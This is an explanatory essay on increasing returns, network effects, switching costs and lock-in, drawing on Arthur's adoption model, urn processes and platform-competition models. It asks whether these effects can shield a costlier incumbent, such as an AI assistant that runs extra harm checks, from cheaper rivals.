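# Can increasing returns protect a costly incumbent from leaner rivals?

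## What are increasing returns, path dependence and lock-in?

Increasing returns to adoption exist when a product or technology becomes more valuable, or cheaper to supply, as more people use it. Economists study them partly because they upset the common expectation that, when two firms do the same work, buyers will move to the cheaper one until the other cuts its costs or closes. This is an example of selection, the process by which competitors with lower costs or faster growth displace the others. Yet some expensive arrangements last a long time. British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in a 2008 encyclopedia entry, reports an estimate by Peter Scott that larger modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent.

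An incumbent is the product, system or firm that holds the leading position. A leaner rival does the same work with less money, computation or time. The extra amount the incumbent spends is a value overhead if it spends it because of what it values. For example, a bakery owner might buy flour only from farms that pay good wages, which adds 20 cents to each loaf. If customers don't taste the difference or care about it, a second bakery across the street can sell the same loaf for 20 cents less. Similarly, an AI coding assistant might use a tenth more computation on every job to check whether its code could harm people other than the customer. A rival that skips the check can deliver the same program with less computation.

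The overhead in both examples is a net cost. A check that also caught bugs would be different, because customers would pay for it and rivals would copy it. Writers who fear that competition will strip costly values out of AI systems mean values that are a net cost.

### Where increasing returns come from

High up-front costs are the simplest source of increasing returns. In *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business*, Arthur (1996) gives the example of Windows. The first disk cost Microsoft $50 million, and each later one cost $3. With no change to the product, the average cost per copy falls from $53 at one million copies to $8 at ten million and $4 at fifty million.

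Learning improves the product as well. A manufacturer that has made more units usually makes the next one better or more cheaply, which economists call learning by doing. Products also improve through use. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, points to supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once actual designs had gained experience in flight. Two technologies are therefore hard to compare fairly, because the one with more users has also had more development. Arthur suspects that steam cars lost to gasoline cars partly for this reason. He cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that engineers could design a steam propulsion system that weighed about the same as a conventional one and had no higher fuel costs.

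A network effect arises on the buyers' side, when a user's benefit rises with the number of other users of the same or a compatible product. In a telephone network the effect is direct, since each new subscriber is one more person to call. Klemperer's definition in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) also requires that adoption by others increase a person's incentive to adopt. Otherwise, existing users would be better off but newcomers would have no reason to follow them.

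Other network effects are indirect and reach the user through a second market. Someone who buys a computer gains nothing directly when a stranger buys the same model, but the stranger's purchase gives programmers a little more reason to write software for it. Arthur explains the rise of Microsoft's DOS this way. Another operating system, CP/M, was well established by 1979. DOS got its start in 1980, when Microsoft made a deal to supply the operating system for IBM's personal computer. The growing number of DOS users encouraged companies such as Lotus to write programs for it, and those programs brought in more users. DOS came to dominate a large part of the market, although computer professionals derided it.

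Software of this sort is a complementary product, meaning one that is worth more when used with another. Complements can lock even a single company into a technology. Puffert observes that railway track and wheels wear out at different times, so whichever a railway replaces has to fit the old gauge, the width between the rails.

Buyers' expectations can also protect an incumbent. A buyer who thinks a product will become the standard has a reason to choose it now, and if enough buyers do so, it becomes the standard. In an extreme case that Klemperer describes, everyone believes that a firm like Microsoft could win the market back with a superior product if it ever lost a group of customers. Everyone therefore chooses that firm, and it never has to make the superior product. Expectations may be the protection that requires the least effort from a costly incumbent, but they are probably also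 the most fragile, because buyers can change their minds in a week, whereas a rival needs years to build up a library of software.

These effects weaken when people can use several competing products at once, which economists call multihoming. Someone with three messaging apps on one phone can try a fourth without giving up any contacts.

### Why a switching cost is a different thing

A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time or learning by moving to a rival. Klemperer's examples are the trouble of closing one bank account and opening another, the effort of learning a new software package, and the free flights a traveller gives up by leaving an airline's frequent-flyer program. In each case the customer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it with another.

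Switching costs do not depend on other customers, so a bank's only customer would still face paperwork to change banks. Network effects do depend on other users, and a telephone network's only subscriber would lose nothing by leaving. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by Joseph Farrell and Klemperer, explains that switching costs give a seller market power over the same buyer later on, while network effects give it market power over other buyers. Arthur lists the training of people who fly and maintain Airbus aircraft as a source of increasing returns, but it is strictly a switching cost, since they need only update their skills for the next Airbus.

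Network effects and switching costs both help a leader keep its installed base, the users it already has, but they can have opposite effects on its ability to win new users. A network effect draws newcomers to the bigger product. With switching costs, a firm that has to charge old and new customers the same price gains more from setting it high the more captive customers it has. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. The high price leaves room for an entrant that goes after new customers only, so large market shares tend to shrink and small ones to grow. Switching costs alone may only delay the departure of existing users.

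### One outcome or several

In the older textbook view, producers face diminishing returns: their costs rise as they expand, so an early lead fades. In Arthur's example, a coffee plantation expands onto less and less suitable land until its costs rise, and many plantations end up sharing the market. Similarly, hydropower becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so it shares the energy market with petroleum. Under diminishing returns, anyone who knew the costs and the buyers' tastes could predict the eventual market shares without knowing who had started first.

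This reasoning fails when costs fall, as economists knew long before they could do much about it. Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, describes an able manufacturer whose growth brings cheaper credit, better machines and more customers, each of which feeds further growth. If the process could run for a hundred years, he and one or two others like him would divide the whole trade between them. Marshall wrote that the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", a phrase that Arthur's *Increasing Returns* takes as a statement of the difficulty. Any of the competing firms could win, and neither their costs nor the demand for their goods determines which one does.

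Marshall meant the phrase as an objection to mathematical economists such as Augustin Cournot. He thought they had reached an implausible conclusion, universal monopoly, without noticing it. He explained why monopoly did not follow by comparing businesses to trees in a forest. A tree grows taller than its neighbours for a time and gets more light, but then loses vigour. A business also rises and then declines, as its founder ages and less energetic people take over. Marshall allowed one large exception, joint-stock companies, which "often stagnate, but do not readily die". Such a company can keep its scale after its founder's energy is gone, so this limit on incumbents is weakest for large modern firms.

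Arthur illustrates the same indeterminacy with an island where many people get cars at about the same time. Drivers may use either side of the road and have no preference. At first the traffic is mixed, but once one side happens to get far enough ahead, the other drivers switch to it for their own safety, and eventually everyone drives on that side. This rapid move to one option once it is far enough ahead is called tipping. A dog running into the road on the first morning might determine which side everyone ends up using, and even an observer who knew every driver's preferences could not have forecast the result.

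Arthur turned this idea into a formal model of adoption, best known from his *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, a short commentary on that article, Page says economists had taken for granted that markets choose the best technology, and credits Arthur with making that claim conditional.

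### Three claims that often run together

People who say that a market has "locked in" to something may mean that history affected the outcome, that the outcome is hard to reverse, or that it is worse than an available alternative. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

Path dependence is the claim that the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and preferences. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, points out that the past can influence what happens in every period without affecting where things settle in the long run. In the fat-cat effect, for example, this year's leader leads because it led last year, but its share slides back towards a steady level whatever the starting point.

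Page also argues that increasing returns are neither sufficient nor necessary for path dependence. Arthur's 1983 paper contains a simple example of increasing returns without path dependence. If all buyers have the same tastes, the first buyer chooses whichever technology is better at that moment, which makes it better still for the second buyer. Every later buyer makes the same choice, so the order of the buyers doesn't affect the outcome.

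Lock-in is a state that small changes in cost or quality no longer overturn. On the island, once everyone drives on one side, a small payment for driving on the other would tempt nobody. Arthur adds that lock-in is not permanent, because technology comes in waves and a position like that of DOS lasts only as long as its wave.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, define lock-in more narrowly than Arthur does, as being stuck with something inferior even though people know of a better alternative and could switch to it at modest cost. Much of the disagreement over lock-in comes from this difference, since a market can easily meet Arthur's definition but not theirs.

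The economists Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate the claim that the outcome is bad with their own version of the road story, in which most people would rather drive on the right. One early driver swerves left to avoid a puddle from a leaking horse trough, others judge it safest to copy him, and everyone ends up driving on the left. They accept that this could happen but doubt that it often does.

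Liebowitz and Margolis sort real cases into three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists and does no harm, as when a boy parts his hair on the left and keeps it that way for life. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be regrettable, but nobody could have known so at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people fail to take a better, feasible course even though they have the information to recognise it. Liebowitz and Margolis regard the first two degrees as commonplace and only the third as a market failure. The long dispute over the QWERTY keyboard is largely about whether it is a third-degree case. Puffert replies that the cases that interest historians usually involve poor foresight, so an outcome can be seriously inefficient even though nobody had the means to avoid it.

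A costly incumbent can survive without meeting the third-degree test. If moving every user to the leaner rival would cost more than it saved, Liebowitz and Margolis would call it efficient to stay with the incumbent, which would then survive despite its overhead.

### Shield or accelerant

Increasing returns could protect a costly incumbent or hasten its defeat. They may protect it because its scale, complementary products and installed base are worth more to buyers than its overhead costs them. Or they may help a leaner rival win sooner, because its lower costs attract a few more users, who then lower its costs further or make its product more useful. The incumbent could then be driven out by an overhead it might have survived in an ordinary market.

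Arthur's Windows figures can illustrate both. In a hypothetical market of twenty million buyers, two sellers each spend $50 million up front and $3 a copy, and one also has a value overhead of $1 a copy. With equal shares, the costly seller's average cost is $9 and the lean seller's is $8. If the costly seller has fifteen million of the buyers, its average cost is $7.33 against the lean seller's $13, and the overhead hardly matters. If the lean seller has the fifteen million instead, its average cost is $6.33 against the costly seller's $14, so the costly seller's disadvantage grows from $1 with equal shares to nearly $8.

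Klemperer notes that economic models can produce "excess inertia", where users find it too hard to move to an incompatible product, or the opposite, "excess momentum". Which occurs depends largely on how buyers form expectations. If they easily coordinate on the best deal, competition can be fiercer than usual, because each buyer cares less about personal taste than about joining the likely winner. A cost advantage then matters a lot. But Klemperer thinks coordination is usually difficult and expectations tend to settle on established firms. When the network is also proprietary, he thinks entry is often nearly impossible for a newcomer.

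## How can a small early lead become permanent?

Before the 1980s, economists could show that increasing returns allowed several outcomes, but they had no good way to explain how a market reached one of them. Arthur (1994) recalls in *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy* that the subject was unwelcome. At a lunch in Berkeley in 1987, one respected economist told him increasing returns did not exist. Another said that if they did, "we couldn't allow them", because every small industry would ask for a subsidy.

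Arthur put chance into the model. If small random events push a market one way or the other, an economist can calculate the odds of each outcome but can't predict the winner. He wrote this up in 1983, using mathematics that an undergraduate could follow, and later decided that the simplicity had hurt the paper with referees. The *American Economic Review* rejected it twice and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* once. The *Economic Journal* published it in 1989, after a second appeal.

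### Two technologies and two types of buyer

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each buyer has to choose A or B on the spot and then keeps it for good. Half of the buyers are type R, who prefer A when both technologies have the same number of users. The other half are type S, who prefer B. Every earlier adopter of a technology makes it more valuable to the next buyer, by an amount r for R buyers and s for S buyers. If nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, the payoffs are:

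| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S buyer | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

The terms aR, bR, aS and bS are what each type of buyer gets from a technology that nobody else uses yet. R buyers prefer A, so aR is larger than bR, and S buyers prefer B, so bS is larger than aS.

An R buyer will choose B if B's payoff has overtaken A's, which happens when

nB − nA > (aR − bR) / r.

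The right-hand side is the strength of the R buyer's preference for A, divided by the value of one extra adopter. If an R buyer values A at 10 units more than B, and each adopter adds 0.1 units, B needs a lead of more than 100 adopters to win that buyer over. By the same reasoning, an S buyer will choose A when

nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s.

Only the order in which buyers arrive is random. Even to an observer who knows all the payoffs, the next buyer is equally likely to be R or S. While A's lead, nA − nB, lies between the two switching points, R buyers choose A and S buyers choose B, so the lead follows a random walk, rising or falling by one with equal probability. Once the lead passes the upper switching point, S buyers choose A too. Every purchase then widens the lead, so no later sequence of buyers can reverse it. The upper switching point is therefore an absorbing barrier, a boundary the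 walk cannot leave after reaching it. The lower switching point is the corresponding barrier for B.

Arthur shows that the lead reaches one of the barriers with probability one, so the two technologies cannot share the market forever. Orders of arrival that avoid both barriers, such as S, R, S, R repeated forever, have probability zero.

Under constant or diminishing returns, early leads don't last and the market ends up evenly divided. With constant returns, r and s are zero and there are no barriers. The lead still wanders, but it grows more slowly than the market. After 10,000 purchases it is typically about 100, which leaves the shares half a percentage point away from an even split. With diminishing returns, both types choose whichever technology is behind once the gap gets wide enough, so the barriers push the lead back towards zero.

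### The chance that A wins

A standard result about gambling gives A's chance of taking the market. Ma (2026), in *First Step Analysis*, considers a gambler who starts with i dollars and bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin until reaching N dollars or running out. After one toss the gambler is equally likely to have i − 1 or i + 1 dollars, so the chance of reaching N from i is the average of the chances from those two amounts. The chances therefore lie on a straight line from 0, with no money, to 1, with N dollars, so the chance from i dollars is i/N. A similar argument, which adds one toss at each step, shows that the game lasts i(N − i) tosses on average.

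In Arthur's model, the gambler's money corresponds to the distance between A's current lead and the barrier at which R buyers desert it. From an even start that distance is (aR − bR)/r. The distance between the two barriers is (aR − bR)/r + (bS − aS)/s. Dividing the first distance by the second gives A's chance of taking the market:

s(aR − bR) / [s(aR − bR) + r(bS − aS)].

A is more likely to win if R buyers strongly prefer it, because they will keep buying it through a longer run of bad luck. A stronger preference for B among S buyers makes A less likely to win.

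*Gambler's ruin*, lecture notes from the University of Leeds, points out that the gambler's chances depend only on how much money she has now, not on how she came by it. Likewise, early events affect the outcome only through the lead they leave behind. A lead of 30 adopters gives A the same advantage whether it built up over the first 30 purchases or over several thousand.

### Adding a cost and a head start

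Arthur's model does not include a value overhead, but one is easy to add. The calculations here extend his model and do not come from his papers.

Suppose R and S buyers have equally strong preferences, worth g, and the same returns per adopter, r, but A's buyers also pay an extra cost, c. R buyers then prefer A by only g − c, while S buyers prefer B by g + c. B therefore takes the market when its lead reaches (g − c)/r, while A needs a lead of (g + c)/r. From an even start, A wins with probability (g − c)/(2g).

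With g = 10, c = 2 and r = 0.1, B needs a lead of 80 to lock in the market and A needs a lead of 120. A wins 40 percent of the time, and lock-in takes 80 × 120 = 9,600 adoptions on average. A cost equal to a fifth of the buyers' preference lowers A's chance of winning by only ten percentage points, from 50 percent, because R buyers keep choosing A while the lead stays between the two barriers. Within that range, the cost moves the barriers but doesn't change the chance that the next buyer chooses A. It would lower that chance if some adopters leaned towards the cheaper technology.

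Stronger returns make the process much faster but hardly change A's chance from an even start, because r cancels out of the formula. With r = 1, the barriers are at 8 and 12, A still wins about 40 percent of the time, and lock-in takes about 96 adoptions. The figures are approximate because adopters come in whole numbers. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that restates the model, the exact barriers lie one adopter further out. With barriers at 9 and 13, A's chance is 41 percent and lock-in takes 117 adoptions. (The appendix's formula for A's chance of winning in the evenly balanced case actually gives B's chance.)

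A head start helps A much more when increasing returns are strong. If A begins with d more adopters than B, its chance of winning is (g − c + rd)/2g. With r = 0.1, a head start of 20 adopters cancels the cost and gives A an even chance. A head start of 50 raises the chance to 65 percent, and one of 120 makes A certain to win. With r = 1, a head start of 2 cancels the cost and one of 12 makes A certain to win.

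A head start can even save a technology that nobody would choose on equal terms. If the cost rises to 12 and neither technology has a lead, R buyers also prefer B, so A loses from the first purchase. But if A already leads by 120 adopters and r is 0.1, it has a 50 percent chance of winning.

A technology might get such a lead because it suited the tastes or conditions of the time when it began. By the time these change, users and supporting equipment have adapted to it. Arthur thinks this is the most common real case. He describes it as a run of R buyers followed by an endless line of S buyers, and gives the programming language FORTRAN as an example. In the worked example with r = 0.1 and a cost of 2, a run of just over 120 R buyers would be enough to make every later S buyer choose A.

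### Arthur's four properties

Arthur concludes that in markets with increasing returns, small early events can determine the outcome, nobody can reliably predict it, it may be inefficient, and small policy changes may not alter it.

The outcome can be inefficient even when every buyer makes the best available choice. Suppose identical buyers choose between A, which is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each of its earlier adopters, and B, which is worth 8 plus 0.3 for each of its own. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that. After 100 purchases, A is worth 20. B would be worth 38 with as many adopters, but it is still worth 8 because nobody has chosen it.

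The second property is inflexibility. In the worked example with r = 0.1 and a cost of 2, S buyers start to choose A when its lead passes 120. A thousand purchases later the lead is about 1,120, and an S buyer gains about 100 by choosing A over B, ten times the buyers' original preference. A subsidy for B of less than that amount would not change any purchases. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to support it at the outset, since the same money has less effect later. He warns against subsidising whichever option has fallen behind just to keep a balance, for example between road and rail, because a small subsidy would do nothing and a large one could drive out the leader.

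The island's drivers illustrated the third property, unpredictability. Arthur defines "small events" as those outside the observer's knowledge, so the outcome can be unpredictable even if nothing in the world is truly random. Someone who knew exactly when each machine would wear out could name the winner.

The fourth property, which Arthur calls non-ergodicity, is a form of path dependence in which these small events do not average out. It is therefore risky to infer from a technology's success that it was better. Arthur applies this to gasoline cars, which seem to have gained their decisive edge over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were temporarily better than existing steam cars. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to gasoline and built gasoline cars in larger numbers. The model shows how such a brief advantage could produce a lasting lead, but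 not that it did in this case. Arthur wrote in 1983 that it remained to be proven whether these properties hold in the actual economy.

### When market share matters

In the random walk, a lead of 120 users has the same effect in a market of 200 as in one of 200,000. In many markets, buyers probably respond more to a technology's share of users than to its numerical lead. Arthur and two Soviet mathematicians, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, studied such cases with urn processes, in which balls of different colours stand for adopters of different technologies.

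*Non-Linear Urn Processes* (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987) starts from a scheme that Polya and Eggenberger formulated in 1923. An urn holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles, because each new ball changes it less than the one before, but it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 100 percent. An industry would spread across regions in this way if every firm were equally likely to produce a spin-off and every spin-off stayed in its parent's region.

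In the general version, the chance q(x) that the next buyer adopts A can be any function of A's current share, x. After n adoptions, the next one changes A's share by (q(x) − x)/(n + 1) on average, an equation that also appears in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025). A's share therefore tends to rise when q(x) is greater than x and to fall when q(x) is less than x. It can settle only where the two are equal.

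Some of these resting points are unstable, meaning that any small deviation from them grows. At a stable one, a technology that slips slightly below its usual share wins a larger share of new buyers than it currently holds and recovers, while one that rises slightly above it wins a smaller share and falls back. *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics* (Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1994) gives the conditions under which a market has some chance of settling at a stable share and no chance of settling at an unstable one.

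Suppose each new buyer asks three existing users which of two technologies, A or B, they have and copies the majority. When A has 60 percent of users, it wins about 65 percent of new buyers, so its share rises. When it has 40 percent, it wins about 35 percent, and its share falls. An even split is unstable, and only 0 and 100 percent are stable.

Dosi and colleagues also consider buyers who sometimes choose the minority technology. If buyers ask three users and follow the majority nine times out of ten, their formula gives two stable outcomes, each with the leader holding about 85 percent of the market. An early lead then becomes a permanent majority but not a monopoly. If buyers follow the majority only eight times out of ten, the only stable outcome is an even split, and the early lead disappears. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear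 feedback*, also treat monopoly as one possible result, depending on the form of the feedback.

As another worked extension, suppose buyers always copy the majority of three users, except that A's extra cost drives one in ten of its would-be buyers to B. A now needs more than two-thirds of the market to hold its position. Above that threshold, its share settles near 83 percent. But a slightly higher cost can eliminate A. If the cost drives away more than one in nine would-be buyers, A has no stable share above zero and eventually disappears, however large its lead was.

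### What the model leaves out

Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's basic model, so there are no prices and no firms to plan a strategy. Dosi and colleagues later added firms that cut their prices to gain share and raise them once they have it. In Arthur's model, payoffs depend only on past adoptions, so buyers have no reason to look ahead. Arthur notes in his 1989 article, however, that rational expectations about later buyers can make lock-in worse. Switching costs also play no part in the model, because buyers never replace what they have bought.

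In the model, technologies improve only through adoption. This assumption favours the leader, because a real rival with few users might still improve through its own research.

The model also assumes that each new adopter adds the same benefit, however many came before. Arthur points out that if the benefits level off as learning runs out, the market becomes more like one with constant returns, and the technologies can share it. In the worked example with r = 0.1 and a cost of 2, suppose each technology stops improving after a thousand adopters. Since lock-in takes 9,600 adoptions on average, both technologies would usually reach their limit first. R buyers would then keep buying A, and S buyers would keep buying B. Lock-in is also not certain when the number of buyers is finite.

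Besides the energy market, Arthur gives cotton spinning as a real example of a shared market. Two machines, the ring and the mule, divided it until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient, but the mule could spin a wider range of cotton grades. Manufacturers had access to different qualities of raw cotton, so some still had a reason to use the mule. A less efficient technology can therefore keep part of a market without an early lead if some buyers need what it does, but this doesn't protect a value overhead that does nothing for buyers.

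## How large a disadvantage can an installed base protect?

Buyers in Arthur's model never replace what they have bought, so a leader is safe once its lead passes a certain threshold. Because most real users can switch, a costly incumbent keeps its position only if its users would lose more by moving to a leaner rival than they would gain from the rival's lower price or better service.

### One user's choice

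Suppose a user of the incumbent gets a benefit v from each of N other users, and would pay a switching cost s to move. The rival is better by a gap g, which comes entirely from the incumbent's value overhead. All amounts are in dollars for the same year of use. A user who expects nobody else to move would gain g, but would lose vN in network benefits and pay s. This user stays unless

g > vN + s.

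With N = 100, v = $0.20 and s = $3, the incumbent can be worse by up to $23 and still keep the user.

Now suppose the users expect to move or stay as a group. They would keep the network if they moved, so each would gain g and lose only s, and they would stay only if the gap was below $3. The largest cost disadvantage that the same installed base can protect therefore ranges from $3 to $23, depending on what users expect each other to do.

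If a user expects a fraction f of the others to move, the user stays as long as g is less than s + vN(1 − 2f).

| Other users expected to move | Largest gap at which the user stays |
|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | $23 |
| 10 of 100 | $19 |
| 25 of 100 | $13 |
| 50 of 100 | $3 |
| 100 of 100 | −$17 |

The negative number in the last row means that a user who is sure everyone else will leave would follow them even to a rival that was $17 worse, because the rival would then have the larger network.

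People usually pay a switching cost once, while the other amounts recur every year. If a user expects to keep the new product for three years, a $3 switching cost comes to $1 a year, and the protected range falls to between $1 and $21.

Few measurements of these quantities exist. *Coordination and Lock-In* cites an estimate by Brynjolfsson and Kemerer that the installed base accounted for up to 30 percent of the price of the leading spreadsheet in the late 1980s. That would leave room for substantial overhead. But Brynjolfsson and Kemerer compared the prices of products with different numbers of users, so part of the estimated effect may come from differences in quality that they could not observe.

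### What users expect

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models a market in which buyers' expectations alone can decide which firm dominates. All the firms have the same costs and make equally good products. Buyers first form beliefs about how many customers each firm will have, and the firms then choose how much to sell. An outcome is possible only if those beliefs prove correct. If the products are incompatible, there may be one such outcome in which a single firm makes all the sales and another in which several firms share them.

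Suppose the most eager buyer would pay $10 for a product that nobody else uses, and each further buyer would pay $1 less than the one before. A network of 20 users adds $30 to what each buyer would pay. If buyers expect one firm to have 20 customers, its most profitable price is about $20, and about 20 people buy. An identical rival that buyers expect to attract nobody would have to pay its customers $10 each to compete.

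The model takes buyers' expectations as given. *Coordination and Lock-In* describes several ways they might form. If buyers expect each other to choose the best deal, the network gives a costly incumbent no protection. If they expect the past winner to win again, or expect one firm to win whatever the others offer, a rival gains nothing from small improvements. It has to be better by enough that each user would switch even if no one else did, which in the example is more than $23.

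Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, had a rule of thumb that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better" to succeed. If that were generally right, an overhead of 10 or 20 percent would hardly threaten an established product. But the rule is a manager's impression, and it probably describes markets where users found it unusually hard to coordinate a switch.

### Who moves first

Even users who all want to move may stay put if they have to move gradually. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, point out that the first people to adopt a new standard bear most of the temporary loss from incompatibility with everyone else, which is one cause of excess inertia. With a gap of $8 in the example, each user would gain $5 from a joint move, but the first to move alone would lose $15.

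*Coordination and Lock-In* recounts Farrell and Saloner's two comparisons for this problem. Horses tied to one another don't wander far, because none can move independently and standing still is the obvious thing to do. Penguins at the edge of the ice want to fish, but each would rather another went first because there may be predators in the water. Better communication would help the horses, but the penguins already know what they all want, so somebody has to compensate the first one in.

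The opposite failure, excess momentum, happens because users who switch ignore the losses of those who stay. Suppose 50 users can switch together and another 50 cannot switch at all. Each switcher loses contact with the 50 who stay, which is worth $10, and pays $3 to switch. If the gap is $15, each switcher gains $2, so all 50 leave. Each user who stays loses $10, so the switchers gain $100 in total while the others lose $500. An incumbent can therefore lose a large part of its base even when its survival would be better for users as a whole.

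Farrell and Saloner also found that an incumbent can keep a rival out permanently with a temporary price cut, because the people who join during the sale enlarge the installed base the rival must later overcome. A rival can help itself by announcing its product early, so that some buyers wait for it. Rapid market growth also helps the rival, because new users have no switching costs and soon outnumber the old ones.

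### When firms set prices

So far the users have paid for the overhead. If the incumbent pays instead, its profits fall, but the limit is the same. Users who expect nobody to move would pay up to $23 more for the incumbent's product than for an equally good rival's. If the rival sells at cost, an incumbent without an overhead can earn $23 per user. One with an overhead of $8 per user can charge the same price and earn $15, and the rival still can't offer users a better deal. The incumbent's profit reaches zero only when the overhead reaches $23.

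The rival can respond with penetration pricing, selling cheaply or at a loss to early users to win later ones. Puffert reports an argument by Liebowitz and Margolis that this should often prevent inferior outcomes, because the owner of a better technology can recover its early losses once the market has moved to it.

In the worked example, suppose the gap is $15 and users move one at a time, looking only at who has already moved. The first user would lose $8 by moving, so the rival has to pay that much. Each move reduces the next user's loss by $0.40, because the rival gains a user and the incumbent loses one. After 20 moves, the rest follow without a subsidy. The subsidies total $84, less than a dollar for each user in the market. If the gap is only $5, the rival has to subsidise 45 users at a total cost of $414. An incumbent is therefore safer with a small overhead than a large one, because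 the rival needs more money to overcome the network and has less to gain from doing so.

This calculation assumes the incumbent does nothing, which is unlikely if it has $23 per user to lose. It also assumes the rival has an owner. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, call such an owner a sponsor. A sponsor can lose money on a technology now because it will collect the profits later. Nobody can do this for an open standard that any firm may supply, so competition between two technologies favors the one with a sponsor if the other has none. An incumbent with an owner can therefore hold off a cheaper open rival more easily than a cheaper proprietary one.

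When both technologies have sponsors, the model favours the one that will be cheaper later. Suppose A costs $10 to supply now and $12 later, while B costs $13 now and $10 later. A is cheaper over the two periods, at $22 against $23, but B wins. The later difference of $2 adds to what B expects to earn as the winner and takes the same amount from what A expects. B will therefore price up to $4 further below its current cost than A will, which outweighs A's current cost advantage of $3. This puts a firm at a disadvantage if its overhead will persist after its other advantages have faded. *Coordination and Lock-In* warns, however, that firms may be unable to predict or borrow against later profits, and concludes that the bias usually favours established products.

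*An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003) tested the case with one sponsor in the laboratory. Two groups of buyers chose in turn between incompatible technologies. The buyers behaved much as the theory predicts, but the overall results gave the theory only mixed support.

In principle, a rival could avoid most of the expense with a contingent contract, in which the price depends on how many others join. With a gap of $8, it could promise each user a refund of slightly more than $15 if nobody else moved, and $0.40 less for each person who did. Every user would gain by accepting, whatever the others did, and if they all accepted, the rival would owe nothing. *Coordination and Lock-In* notes that such contracts are rare. Customers may doubt that a new firm could afford the refunds, or suspect hidden conditions. Payments may also attract people who sign up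 but never use the product, and so don't make the network more valuable to others.

### Can a worse platform stay dominant?

Looking at only one round of competition overstates how safe the incumbent is, because a rival that looks ahead can afford to lose money now to become the next incumbent. *Dynamic competition with network externalities* (Halaburda, Jullien and Yehezkel, 2020) models two platforms that compete in this way over many periods. All users are alike and join the same platform, and they can switch freely. The platform that won the last period is "focal", meaning that users expect each other to join it again. They do so unless the other platform is better even for someone who joins it alone.

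Suppose the full network benefit is $20, as in the example. With one period, a worse focal platform wins if the quality gap is less than $20. With two periods, the limit falls to $20/(1 + 2δ), where δ is today's value of a dollar of profit next period. If δ is 0.9, the limit is about $7.

To see why, suppose the gap is $10. In the last period, the better platform would earn $30 if it were focal, because it would have both the network and the higher quality. The worse platform would earn only $10. Those profits are worth $27 and $9 in the first period, so the better platform is willing to pay users up to $27 each to join. The worse platform can keep them for $10 less because it is focal, but it would still have to lose $17 to gain $9, so it gives up and the better platform wins both periods.

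Each additional period increases the better platform's advantage. With δ at 0.9, the formula that Halaburda and colleagues derive gives these limits:

| Periods of competition | Largest gap that a worse focal platform survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 |
| 2 | $7.14 |
| 3 | $3.31 |
| 5 | $0.89 |
| 10 | $0.04 |

If δ is below one half, some protection remains no matter how many periods there are. At 0.4, for example, the limit never falls below $4. If δ is above one half, the limit shrinks towards zero as the number of periods grows. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a dollar loses half its present value if it arrives in about seven years, so δ is above one half for any period shorter than about seven years.

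These results depend on everyone knowing when the last period will come. If competition has no known end, the worse platform can again survive. With δ at 0.9, it can stay dominant forever at any gap below $16. But in another equilibrium the better platform takes over at once, and the model does not determine which will happen. Above $16, the better platform always wins.

The worse platform survives because both firms expect that it would fight to win back the market if it lost it. With a gap of $10, it would have to give up $30 per user to do so. It would then earn $10 in every later period, worth $90 at the time of the fight, so the threat is credible. The better platform therefore expects to lose whatever it gains and doesn't spend money on attracting users. If the firms expected the better platform to fight instead, the worse one would hold back.

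Few markets have a known final period, so the version without one seems more realistic. In that version, the incumbent is safe only if its rivals believe it is, which supports a weaker conclusion than the $16 figure might suggest. Halaburda and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hossain and Morgan in which the more efficient platform always won over time.

Switching costs give much less protection in the same framework. If buyers face a switching cost s instead of receiving a network benefit, and there is no known final period, the incumbent survives only if the gap per period is below s(1 − δ). With s at $3 and δ at 0.9, the limit is 30 cents, which is the interest on the switching cost. A switching cost doesn't depend on other buyers, so there is no second equilibrium in which a worse platform survives because buyers expect it to.

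Halaburda and colleagues also let each platform's quality change at random from one period to the next, with one platform better on average. If the changes are large enough compared with the network benefit, either platform can win in any period. The platform that is better on average then competes harder, because it is more likely to keep the market once it wins. When the firms care enough about the future and the average difference is large, the platform that is worse on average can lose the market even when it is focal and temporarily better. A value overhead lowers a platform's average quality, so it does more harm here than a temporary setback of the same size.

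### Multihoming, adapters and small networks

The limit of $23 assumes that someone who leaves the incumbent loses touch with everyone who stays. Multihoming, or using both products, lowers that limit. If 60 of the 100 other users have both products, a person who drops the incumbent loses contact with only 40 people, a loss worth $8. Adding the $3 switching cost gives a limit of $11. If everyone has both products, only the switching cost remains, so the limit is $3.

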